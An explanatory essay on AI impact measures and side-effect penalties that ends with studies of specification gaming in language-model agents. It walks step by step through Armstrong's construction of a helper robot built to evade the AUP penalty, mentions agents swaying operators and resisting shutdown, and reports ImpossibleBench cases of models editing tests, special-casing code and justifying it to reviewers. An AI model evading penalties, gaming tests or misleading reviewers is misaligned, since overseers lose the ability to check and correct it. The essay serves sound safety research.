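With the discount factor used in SafeLife, 0.97, a change that takes three steps to undo can shift an ability by at most 2.9, while a permanent one can shift it by up to 33.3. The agent could therefore move a crate out of its way and incur only a small penalty. The state-change penalty is the same for a moved crate as for a wedged one.

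AUP still allowed a good deal of damage, and when the task was to remove red cells, it prevented only about a quarter. The score also left out the yellow patterns, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent spared them as well. The penalty shapes what the agent has learned by the end of training, but the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the same boards they had trained on, and damage tended to rise as the number of different boards grew. Even so, the worst version of AUP did less damage than the unpenalised agent for every number of boards they tried.

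Some of the results are hard to explain. In the small worlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. Replacing the compressed number with a simpler random summary of the screen cut damage by 48% on the board with spawners and made little difference elsewhere. The agent was still sensitive to the penalty weight. With a final λ of 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. One goal was enough, which is encouraging, but because that goal was arbitrary, it is difficult to predict which side effects it will miss on a new task.

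### The robot's abilities and the owner's

AUP protects the robot's abilities, but people care mostly about their own. If a robot that can't drive drops its owner's car keys down a drain, she is stranded, but the robot's abilities are almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues mention a related gap, that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary abilities. For example, a robot that posts a rude letter to its owner's employer changes her life a great deal, but its ability to make coffee stays the same.

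Two recent papers start from this limitation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and puts a constraint based on harm to the recipient ahead of the agent's task. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene in a whole group of agents. With either approach, designers have to specify whose abilities count and then model that person as well as the robot.

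### How a subagent escapes the penalty

Stuart Armstrong found a more serious problem, which comes from the same focus on the agent's own abilities. In *Appendix*, a post about how a subagent could become powerful, he imagines a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. It earns its reward when a robot stands on the button. Every few squares, an alcove contains a teleporter that permanently gives any robot entering it the power to go anywhere. The designers want to prevent that, so they add one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button accessible only by teleporting.

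At first the penalty works. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would make it better at reaching the red button and moving away would make it worse, so it zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove. But if it has spare parts to hand, it can do something else. Armstrong's later post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), fills in the details of the construction:

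1. The robot assembles a second robot beside it, without legs. Its own quickest route to the red button is the same as before, so its measured ability doesn't change.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and after that to follow whatever policy the first robot chose for it.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. For two turns the newcomer can neither help nor hinder, so the measured ability still doesn't change.
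4. The first robot does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, its penalty is then zero on every turn, whatever the second robot does.
5. The second robot walks into the nearest alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button.

Armstrong calculates that this pays whenever building the second robot takes at least three turns less than walking to the button.

In the tea example, the robot could build a helper programmed to respond if the first robot turns to one of its four auxiliary goals. The helper would then assist or obstruct it until it does exactly as well as it would have done before. Otherwise, the helper takes over the building's supplies and makes the tea. The first robot's abilities stay at 8, 2, 6 and 4, so the penalty is zero. If building the helper takes 0.4 points of effort, the plan scores 9.6 and beats the tea bag at every λ. Raising the penalty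 weight stopped the direct takeover, but here it makes the helper more attractive.

Comparing longer futures helps somewhat. If the rollouts assume that the first robot does nothing, the helper can't tell those imagined futures from the real one, because the first robot really is doing nothing. The helper then has to respect some limits, much as it would under the plain inaction baseline.

Armstrong gives a second example of how loose those limits are. A robot starts eight turns from a red button and is penalized if it gets any closer. To reach the blue button without a penalty, it has to take a 28-turn detour. A helper can walk straight past the red button and arrive in nine turns, so building one saves time if it takes fewer than 19. The helper passes within a step of the red button, but the penalty depends only on the first robot's ability to press it, and that robot is still eight turns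 away. The helper still must not press the red button. In effect, the rule has changed from "don't become able to press it" to "don't press it", which is much less restrictive for a powerful machine.

The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities too, but that requires a way to tell a helper from other objects. Armstrong asks what would happen if the first robot set a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask how well the boulder could pursue another goal, and a helper with a fixed program is not very different. The trick also works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the helper would obey its shouted orders, the helper's abilities would count as the first robot's own.

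When the penalty covers losses as well as gains, the helper has more conditions to meet, though Armstrong thinks it could meet them. He compares the helper to someone who carries hardly any cash but has a bank card, and so can always get more.

The agent can also lower the penalty without a second machine by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, a robot might fit the storeroom with a lock that shuts it out whenever it tries to use the supplies for anything but tea, and then take all the building's supplies.

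Armstrong's comparison of measures complicates the choice between abilities and states. He judged that an agent could probably build such a helper under AUP, and that the helper would mostly neutralise the penalty. Under relative reachability, or a penalty based on a long list of variables, he thought the agent could build one but would gain much less. Relative reachability is meant to stop an agent from destroying options, and an agent with a helper is still penalised for doing that. AUP is also meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and the helper defeats that part.

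All of this is theoretical, and most of it considers a single auxiliary goal. With hundreds of goals, the helper would have to hold hundreds of abilities steady at once. Armstrong replies that the helper would itself be intelligent, and that it would only need to get the penalty below the one for doing the job honestly.

### Turner's replies

In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power. He called this the main open challenge for impact measures. But he thought the fault lay in the formula's design, and he didn't think it showed that designers would have to specify human values after all.

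In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one commenter suggested that a robust measure would have to include a lot of specific information about its environment, perhaps including rules for who is responsible for what. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is to blame depends on things like Carl's age. Turner disagreed, saying that there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments and that responsibility was a red herring. The SafeLife results support his first claim, but they can't settle Armstrong's objection because the agent in SafeLife had no way to build another agent. It could only move, create or destroy cells, and wait.

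Turner also proposed a repair in February 2020. A helper works by holding the auxiliary abilities steady while something else grows, so he dropped the auxiliary goals and used the agent's own task instead. The new penalty is

max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) / (V(now) − Q(∅)).

V(a) and V(∅) are how well the agent can expect to do at its task from the next step onwards, after acting or after doing nothing. V(now) is how well it can do from its present state, and Q(∅) is how well it can do if it first wastes a turn. The formula leaves out the reward for the current step, so the robot isn't penalised for delivering today's tea. Controlling the storeroom does count, because it means more tea every day from now on. A lock that held the robot's tea-making ability constant would also stop it from making the extra tea, which was its reason for seizing the storeroom. In a small check with the off-switch world,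 the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. The original formula without a world model had failed there for weights up to 1.

Armstrong answered with a timing trick, which Turner credits to another reader, Ofer. If the robot finishes its helper on schedule, the helper holds the robot back for one turn and then makes as much tea as it can. If the robot pauses for a turn, the helper is ready one turn later and starts making tea immediately. The expected amount of tea is the same either way, so no single turn of building counts as a gain over doing nothing. Once the helper is running, the robot can stand idle with no penalty. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. The problem had remained after all his other improvements, which he took as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the rest.

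He has since rejected an assumption behind these formulas, that a reward function specifies the goal of the agent trained on it. He now compares a reward signal to a setting for how much each piece of experience changes the agent. If he is right, an agent trained with AUP might never look for ways round the penalty, because it wouldn't be trying to minimise it. It might also not be cautious in situations unlike its training. Armstrong's argument depends on this question because it concerns a planner that searches for the highest score, but the SafeLife results don't, since they record what trained agents did.

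### When another agent would have done it anyway

The two robots are an example of the backup problem. Each had almost no measured impact because the other would have made the tea. AUP changes this problem a little because it measures whether a robot's choice affects that robot's own abilities.

Suppose either robot will seize the building's supplies if the other doesn't. Under AUP, the first robot avoids a penalty for taking them if the second would have shared the key, but not if the second would have kept it. In the earlier table, the first robot's abilities add up to 38 after it takes the supplies. If it did nothing and the second robot took the supplies and shared the key, the first robot's abilities would also add up to 38, so the penalty for taking the supplies is zero. If the second robot kept the key, the total might be only 10. Taking the supplies would then change the total by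 28, and the penalty would be very large.

A capable robot can build a second robot to help it get around the penalty. Armstrong's timing trick is a backup problem of this kind, in which the helper does on a later turn whatever the first robot leaves undone. A penalty that adds up the abilities of both robots would catch the shared key, but it would again have to specify which machines to include.

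### What later designs have kept

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP as one part of a larger objective. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. He weights them so that a high task score can never make up for a failure on the others. Because low impact takes priority over making tea, the designers don't need a λ that balances tea against vases.

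His version also allows for an agent that can't observe everything. In the single-step case, the impact penalty is

(1/k) × Σᵢ |E[uᵢ | b] − E[uᵢ | b′]|,

where b is what the agent believes about the state of the world before acting, b′ is what it believes afterwards, and each of the *k* functions uᵢ rates a state between 0 and 1. One of them might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that was 99% sure the switch worked and is only 59% sure after moving a cable would add 0.4/k to its penalty. This formula compares ratings of states directly, so it protects an ability only if somebody has written that ability into one of the ratings. In that respect it is closer to a list of protected facts than to Turner's original method.

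Nayebi requires every agent that the first one creates to inherit all five scores. That would block Armstrong's helper, whose whole advantage is having fewer restrictions than its maker. But the rule applies to an explicit command for creating an agent, so it wouldn't obviously cover a machine that the robot assembles from spare parts, and the boulder problem arises again. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that a hacker has altered, will ever break the rules, although it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

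The guarantees also depend on how accurately the agent has learned each score. Nayebi says the signals for honesty and low impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and extending the impact score to robot control is still in progress.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of Turner's penalty for language-model agents but replace abilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. They object that AUP requires learned values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and guarantees nothing about how often things go wrong. Their system adjusts λ as it runs:

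new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of bad outcomes the designers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 5%, a bad outcome with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each action without one lowers it by 0.005. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. This goes some way towards solving the old problem of setting the weight, provided that somebody notices each bad outcome and that none of them is too serious to happen even once. If the tea robot's helper quietly empties the storeroom and nobody records a loss, λ goes down.

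## Would learning preferences, asking people or optimising less solve it?

Most of the impact measures so far try to define change without reference to what people value. In *Reversible changes* (2019), Armstrong used the example of a bucket of water to argue that no such definition can work. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the bucket stands at the edge. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

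Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back in. If someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of hard work. If the water comes from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, the robot can never restore it.

Almost any action destroys something that a person could conceivably treasure, so a robot that avoided all such losses would do nothing. It therefore can't walk round every bucket. It has to kick a bucket when doing so is useful and nobody minds, and both conditions depend on human preferences. A tea robot has the same problem with an old tin of leaves, which could be this week's supply or a dead grandmother's last present.

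Turner replied that this was the wrong framing. Kicking the bucket would change the robot's ability to pursue many auxiliary goals, so a robot using AUP would walk round it, which does no harm. Armstrong accepted this for the pool but said the robot has to kick the equivalent of the bucket in other cases. Another commenter suggested counting only predictable effects on large amounts of energy. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot would foresee the explosion and leave the bucket alone. This rule needs no human judgement, but it would not protect the husband's bathwater, because no large amount of energy depends on it.

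Arbital's example of painting cars pink raises the same difficulty with consequences that the designers want to allow. Arbital considers exempting only the consequences that most methods share. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice the paint, while very few leave self-replicating nanomachines behind, so the designers could allow the first consequence and not the second without mentioning values. But an agent told to shut down a nuclear power station should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some, and the exemption gives it no reason to release less than is typical.

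The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the objection in general terms in a 2019 newsletter, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. He thought it hard for a measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophe) and useful all at once. Impact measures aim for objectivity and safety, and he expected them to be less useful as a result. The bucket example helps explain why, since a measure with no information about values can't distinguish the precious bucket from the others. A planner using it therefore has to protect every bucket or risk losing the one that matters.

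Large changes can also be good. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, Schimpf and Fluri argue that a well-designed AI might have to do something drastic, such as preventing the development of a dangerous AI. They examined relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task method, and concluded that none of them can distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones.

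Schimpf and Fluri also describe a case in which the future-task method stops working. Suppose a fire would have destroyed the flat if the robot had done nothing, but the robot puts it out. The imaginary reference agent is now in a burnt-out flat where it can't complete any future task. The robot earns the extra reward only for tasks that both agents can complete, so it no longer earns anything for keeping the vase whole. In Schimpf and Fluri's own example, a hostile AI destroys the world in the simulated baseline, and the AI that prevented this in reality loses its incentive to avoid side effects. They argue this from the formula and did not test it in an experiment.

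### Why keep a separate impact term?

Krakovna agrees with much of this. On AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, but she didn't think independence mattered much. Designers can put preferences into the way the agent represents the world, or into the weights on the options it must preserve. For example, a robot that records only how much water is in a bucket will treat all full buckets as equivalent, which is fine for most buckets.

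Choosing the representation is difficult, though. An agent that can't perceive air molecules won't count their movements as impact, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in the room, as one contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* pointed out.

One reply is that designers who have to learn human preferences anyway might as well learn all of them and drop the impact term. A contributor to the same discussion argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. If measuring impact requires most of what an agent would need to know about human values, treating it as a separate problem saves the designers little work.

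Armstrong argued that low impact needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Two flatmates may disagree about politics, religion and how to make tea, but neither wants the carpet to catch fire. Krakovna was less certain that learning an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general. She argued for keeping it separate because that makes the reward easier to interpret. People can inspect a part of the reward that explicitly covers low impact, whereas a single learned reward would mix it with everything else.

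A contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed to a method that infers some of people's preferences from the starting state, without further human input. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still whole after years in a busy hallway, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The starting state gives much less evidence about dangers that nobody has faced yet, and a strong planner is likely to create some of those.

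### Learning which side effects people mind

Designers often discover side effects only after people start using a system. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two robot vacuum cleaners that caused side effects while performing their task as their makers had modelled it. One, in South Korea, sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only when people in Asia began to use the machines. The other, in Florida, ran over animal faeces and carried on cleaning, which spread the mess round the house.

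If nobody can list such effects in advance, the agent could learn about them as it acts. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that collects feedback about side effects, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions it hasn't tried, and replans using those predictions. The agent keeps the penalty separate from the task reward instead of combining them with a weight λ. The task comes first, but the designers allow some slack, which is the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

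Suppose the robot can carry the tea straight across a cream rug in 40 seconds, dripping as it goes, or walk round the rug in 46. The method sets the slack to the difference between the best plan overall and the best plan that causes no side effects, here six seconds. Slack is easier to interpret than λ, because the owner can say how long she is willing to wait without deciding how many seconds a stain is worth. If no plan avoids the stain, the calculation gives an infinite slack and the owner has to choose a limit herself.

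Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, each on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, an agent pushed a box over surfaces that could get dirty. In the other, a car could save time by driving fast through puddles, but a splash carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby. The results varied with the kind of feedback.

| Feedback from a person | Result when the agent could avoid side effects | Main drawback |
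|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction after 500 samples | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Rejection of every harmful action in a random sample | Large reduction after 500 samples | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Rejection of severely harmful actions only | Smaller reduction | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections while the agent works | Needed few samples | Someone has to watch constantly |
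| Demonstrations of the whole task | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations didn't always help | No information about situations outside the demonstrations |

Agents could also learn by acting in a simulator that reported the penalties. For comparison, the researchers adapted an agent with a relative-reachability penalty to their setting. It did badly when it had to learn about the side effects from random samples but sometimes came close to the best possible result when it knew them perfectly, so the hard part was finding out which effects people minded.

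The experiments also reproduced a version of the bucket problem. When the box-pushing agent's description of the world left out the type of surface, it could not learn properly which squares to avoid, because the same action seemed sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless. A tea robot that represents milk but not who owns it would have the same problem if people objected to its using the neighbour's milk. With a better description it could learn from a single complaint, but a strong planner might find a form of theft unlike anything in its feedback. It would then be guessing at the penalty, and plans whose penalties it underestimated would rank higher.

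Putting the task first also makes this method unsuitable for serious harm. If the slack is six seconds and avoiding a toddler takes ten, the robot runs into the toddler. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the approach is not meant for safety-critical side effects, which call for redesigning and retesting the system. Nayebi's ordering, which puts low impact above the task, avoids this problem. The 2022 method also covers only harm that occurs immediately after an action, so it would miss the food that spoils hours after the robot leaves the fridge open.

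The agent also isn't safe until it has learned. Schimpf and Fluri make this objection to relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method, which all need a warm-up period. If the agent learns in a simulator, its knowledge may not carry over to a real kitchen, and if it learns in the kitchen, it may do damage first. An agent that learns from complaints can also do damage before it learns, which is tolerable when the damage is a stained rug but not when it is a gas explosion.

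Sometimes the owner can reduce the harm a robot does by changing the room, for example by moving a rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot shows a person a few examples of how it plans to do its task, and the person rearranges the room so that the plan does less harm, provided the robot can still finish with an acceptable loss of reward. The robot doesn't have to learn anything about side effects. This would work well for a vase on a narrow plinth, but the person has to predict what the robot will do from those few examples.

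### Asking before large changes

Instead of learning a penalty, an agent could ask people about the changes it plans to make. Arbital suggests that an impact measure might be useful for this even if it can't serve as a penalty. The agent would list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size and show them to its operators, who would approve the ones they wanted. For a cancer cure, they could approve a larger population and healthier patients, and tell the agent to keep all other effects small. The measure would only have to ensure that the list included every large effect, since the operators would judge which effects were good.

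That is a weaker requirement, but the bucket problem remains. If the measure ranks the loss of the husband's bathwater below a slightly warmer kitchen, the operators may stop reading before they reach the bathwater. Arbital also warns that an agent could have a reason to influence its operators. If approved effects are not penalised, the agent scores better when people approve more of them, and it may describe its plan in whatever way is most likely to get approval.

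A more precise version comes from Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), whose method Saisubramanian and colleagues summarise. The agent starts with a list of features it might not be allowed to change and treats them all as locked. If it can finish the task without changing any, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks a person about a few of them and plans again with the answers. The same researchers later added a way to tell when side effects are unavoidable, in which case the agent stops.

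The agent chooses its questions by minimising regret, which is how much worse off it could end up than if it had asked the best question. Suppose the robot may ask one question before making tea. Tea is worth 10 points with fresh milk and 8 with powdered, but both kinds of milk are locked. If the robot asks about the fresh milk, it could lose at most 8 points, because the owner might refuse when she would have allowed the powder. Asking about the powder could lose it 10, because she might refuse that when she would have allowed the fresh milk. The robot therefore asks about the fresh milk.

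In this setting, a robot makes no tea until it has permission to change something, which is a safer default than making tea until somebody objects. But the method protects only the features on the list. If the list includes "whole vase" but not "salt balance of the water", the robot won't ask about the salts.

Asking people may also require too many questions. In the comments on Schimpf and Fluri's post, a reader proposed that an AI should report to a supervisor whenever it can't finish its task without a large side effect. The reply was that almost every decision has conflicting outcomes, so people might have to make nearly all the decisions themselves. The reader then suggested training the AI to predict the supervisor's answers and letting it act alone when it was confident enough. It is unclear how to set that threshold, because confidence depends on the number of options. An AI that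 sees ten equally good ways to make tea may give each a 10% chance of being the supervisor's choice, even though she would be happy with any of them.

People also have to understand what they are approving. An owner can answer a question about fresh milk, but she may not know whether to allow a new enzyme that a system has designed to duplicate strawberries. Asking works best when the plan is simple enough that the person could have thought of it herself.

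### Choosing at random from the best tenth

The remaining response changes how the agent chooses a plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a good set of ordinary plans instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the idea.

The designers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under ordinary behaviour, such as what people would do if asked to make tea. The agent ranks these plans by expected score and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of those at random, with more common plans still more likely to be chosen. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what people would do. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the plans people might carry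 out.

The safety guarantee follows from the way the probabilities change. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer drops every plan outside the best fraction. The plans that it keeps had a total probability of q, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. A plan on the boundary may get less than that. For every plan, therefore,

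Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. So with q = 0.1, the quantilizer does, on average, at most ten times as much harm as people do.

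Suppose people make tea by robbing the neighbour on one morning in a thousand, and that the theft does 50 units of harm while every other way of making tea does none. In the earlier example, stealing the neighbour's tea scored highest at a penalty weight of 1, so it always falls within the best-scoring fraction.

| Agent | Chance of robbing the neighbour | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
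| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Maximiser | certain | 50 |

The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers haven't thought of, so they don't have to define theft, list the contents of the neighbour's flat or choose a baseline. Sampling from people's plans also avoids much of the value-neutrality objection, because people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Somebody who knows whose bathwater is in the bucket will rarely kick it over, so a robot that samples from that person's plans will rarely do so either.

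The same reasoning applies to a robot that builds a helper to get round its penalty. If only one tea-maker in a billion would build such a helper, the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so is at most one in 100 million. MIRI similarly argues that an agent that only has to reach a good enough score might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to reach it, but that a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building one is rare in the base distribution. MIRI also says that no other strategy does better within the same limit on harm.

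### Where the guarantee runs out

A tenfold increase is acceptable only if ordinary behaviour is safe enough. If one person in 10,000 burns the house down while making tea, and those who do are among the fastest, a quantilizer that ranks plans by speed may burn it down once in 1,000 attempts. The base distribution also has to be accurate. If the designers' model of human behaviour overestimates the probability of robbery a hundredfold, the guarantee against robbery is a hundred times weaker.

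MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, possibly because the increases in probability multiply. If the robot quantilizes each of four steps separately with q = 0.1, then by the formula each step can make an unusual choice ten times more likely, and a particular sequence of four can become 10,000 times more likely than it is among people. The robot can avoid this by choosing one complete plan at the start, but that is difficult if it works in the flat for years and has to respond to what happens there.

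Another condition concerns benefits that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true value of a plan as its score plus an unknown correction. The correction is negative if the plan breaks a vase that the score ignores, and positive if it does something nice that the score ignores. Suppose that among people's plans the average correction is no worse than −k, and that no single correction is better than +c. Then

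expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

Because of the last term, unscored benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose nine tea-makers out of ten chat with the owner while the kettle boils, which she enjoys but the score doesn't include. Each chat is worth +1. The tenth tea-maker hurries and leaves the gas on, which is worth −9. The average correction is zero, so people's behaviour looks fine overall. But the hurried tea arrives soonest and scores highest, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only the hurried plans. Its average correction is −9, the worst the formula allows with k = 0 and c = 1. The earlier bound still holds, since the expected harm has risen tenfold, from 0.9 to 9, but the robot's plans leave out the chats that offset the harm.

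The guarantee disappears if the unscored benefits have no upper limit. A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, considers what happens when benefits are unlimited but losses are bounded. The best guarantee then comes from either copying people or picking the top-scoring plan. Quantilizing is the right choice when plans can be much worse than they look but not much better, which seems true of strange ways to make tea.

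Carey also warns against a similar-sounding method, in which an agent maximises a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to people. If the score is high enough, such an agent may choose something no person would do. The demonstrations contain no evidence about how bad that action is, so the possible loss has no limit. A quantilizer, by contrast, never chooses a plan with zero probability in its base distribution.

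In practice, the benefit of quantilizers over plain imitation has been uneven. Carey trained agents on three computer games with a flawed score and compared them by the result he really wanted. The maximisers gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better.

| Game | Flawed score | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
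| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but in the detailed results imitation did better in two of the three games. The exception was pinball, which was also the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents were neural networks trained to copy the best fraction q of the demonstrations. A network can copy them badly, and a smaller q gives it fewer examples to learn from. Pinball had only 380 demonstrations in total.

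A quantilizer may be enough for making tea. People already make it well and seldom do much damage, so the best tenth of their attempts should be good and reasonably safe. Duplicating a strawberry is different because almost nothing a person would try would work. If one human plan in a trillion succeeded, q would have to be about one in a trillion for the agent to succeed reliably, and the bound would then allow a trillion times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

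## Do today's AI systems game constraints of this kind?

The planners in the earlier sections were imaginary or acted in small simulated worlds. Researchers can now run similar tests on language-model agents, which use the kind of model behind chatbots to choose actions such as running a command or sending an email. In some of these tests, agents usually satisfy the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. But no test has told an agent to make tea while changing nothing else, and much of what people call specification gaming is a different failure.

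### Rule-breaking, unmentioned damage and loopholes

The robot breaks a rule if it enters the neighbour's flat after its owner has forbidden it to. It causes unmentioned damage if it knocks over a vase that nobody told it to protect. It uses a loophole if it follows the wording of its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, for example by leaving the owner's flat unchanged and making the tea with the neighbour's milk.

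The worry about the tea instruction is that an agent could exploit loopholes, which an impact penalty can make more attractive. To tell whether a real agent exploited a loophole or broke a rule, one has to know its exact instructions, because the same action can be either, depending on the wording.

### Coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents programming tasks that no honest attempt can pass, much as no one can make tea and change nothing else. It adapts tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which contains faults in real software projects that the agent has to repair. Each task comes with a description in English and automated tests of the finished code.

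Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the description. If a function should return 4 when its input is 2, an altered test might require 5. In the "one-off" version of a task, the altered test replaces the original. In the "conflicting" version, both tests are present, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Code that follows the description fails either way, so any agent that passes has cheated.

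In the main experiments, the agents had instructions to follow the description, not to modify the tests and not to shape the code to pass them. If a test contradicted the description, they were supposed to stop and explain. They therefore always had an honest option, just as the tea robot can stand still, but taking it meant failing the tests. They received feedback after each failed attempt and could try up to ten times.

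GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. Rates on the puzzles were much lower (2.9% for GPT-5 on the one-off version), perhaps partly because the agents had no tools, since most models cheated more when given them.

Some agents edited the tests, while others left them unchanged and wrote code to get past them. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text in order to pass two tests that required different answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-4.1 wrote code that looked for a name used in the test and returned the expected answer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all of these methods.

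The figures of 76% and 54% are better evidence of disobedience than of exploiting loopholes. Editing the tests broke the rules. The main instructions also forbade shaping the code to pass the tests, so the other methods broke a rule in the main results too. Zhong and colleagues point out that these other methods technically comply with the instruction not to modify tests. They would be loopholes if that were the only rule.

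An experiment with looser instructions comes closer to the tea case. It used the conflicting puzzles, and the agents could submit code but not edit the tests. The loosest instruction was to implement the function as described, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified, which is impossible with these puzzles. Given this instruction, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The rate stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the words about passing the tests. The resulting code passes the tests without implementing the function as described, much as coloured water gets past a camera without being tea.

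Several changes reduced the cheating:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loose ones | On the puzzles, GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% and o3 from over 85% to 33% | On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell only from 66% to 54% |
| An option to stop and call a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
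| Hiding the tests | Fell almost to zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Agents could no longer cheat by editing them | Other methods still worked |
| One attempt instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 80% |

If the tea robot had an option to stop, it could report that nobody can make tea without changing something else, instead of searching for a plan that only appears to satisfy the instruction. The results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that this option is worth providing, and it has little downside.

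Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more often on tasks that were easy in their original version. This fits the idea that finding loopholes takes skill, since an agent has to understand a piece of software before it can get around its tests.

Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check the agents' transcripts for cheating. The reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one task, an agent had to stop a program from relying on an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The agent gave it priority and explained this as backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

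### Loopholes outside programming

AI companies train their models heavily on programming tasks with automated tests, so cheating on such tests might be a special case. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used eight settings, five of which involve no coding. The distinction between the three behaviours in the last column below is not from the paper.

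| Setting | What counted as gaming | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the feedback link more often with hostile customers | Rule-breaking, since the instructions required the link |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of a missing article | Loophole, since the automated check looked mainly at the format |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant | Loophole, since "ignore" was a permitted answer |
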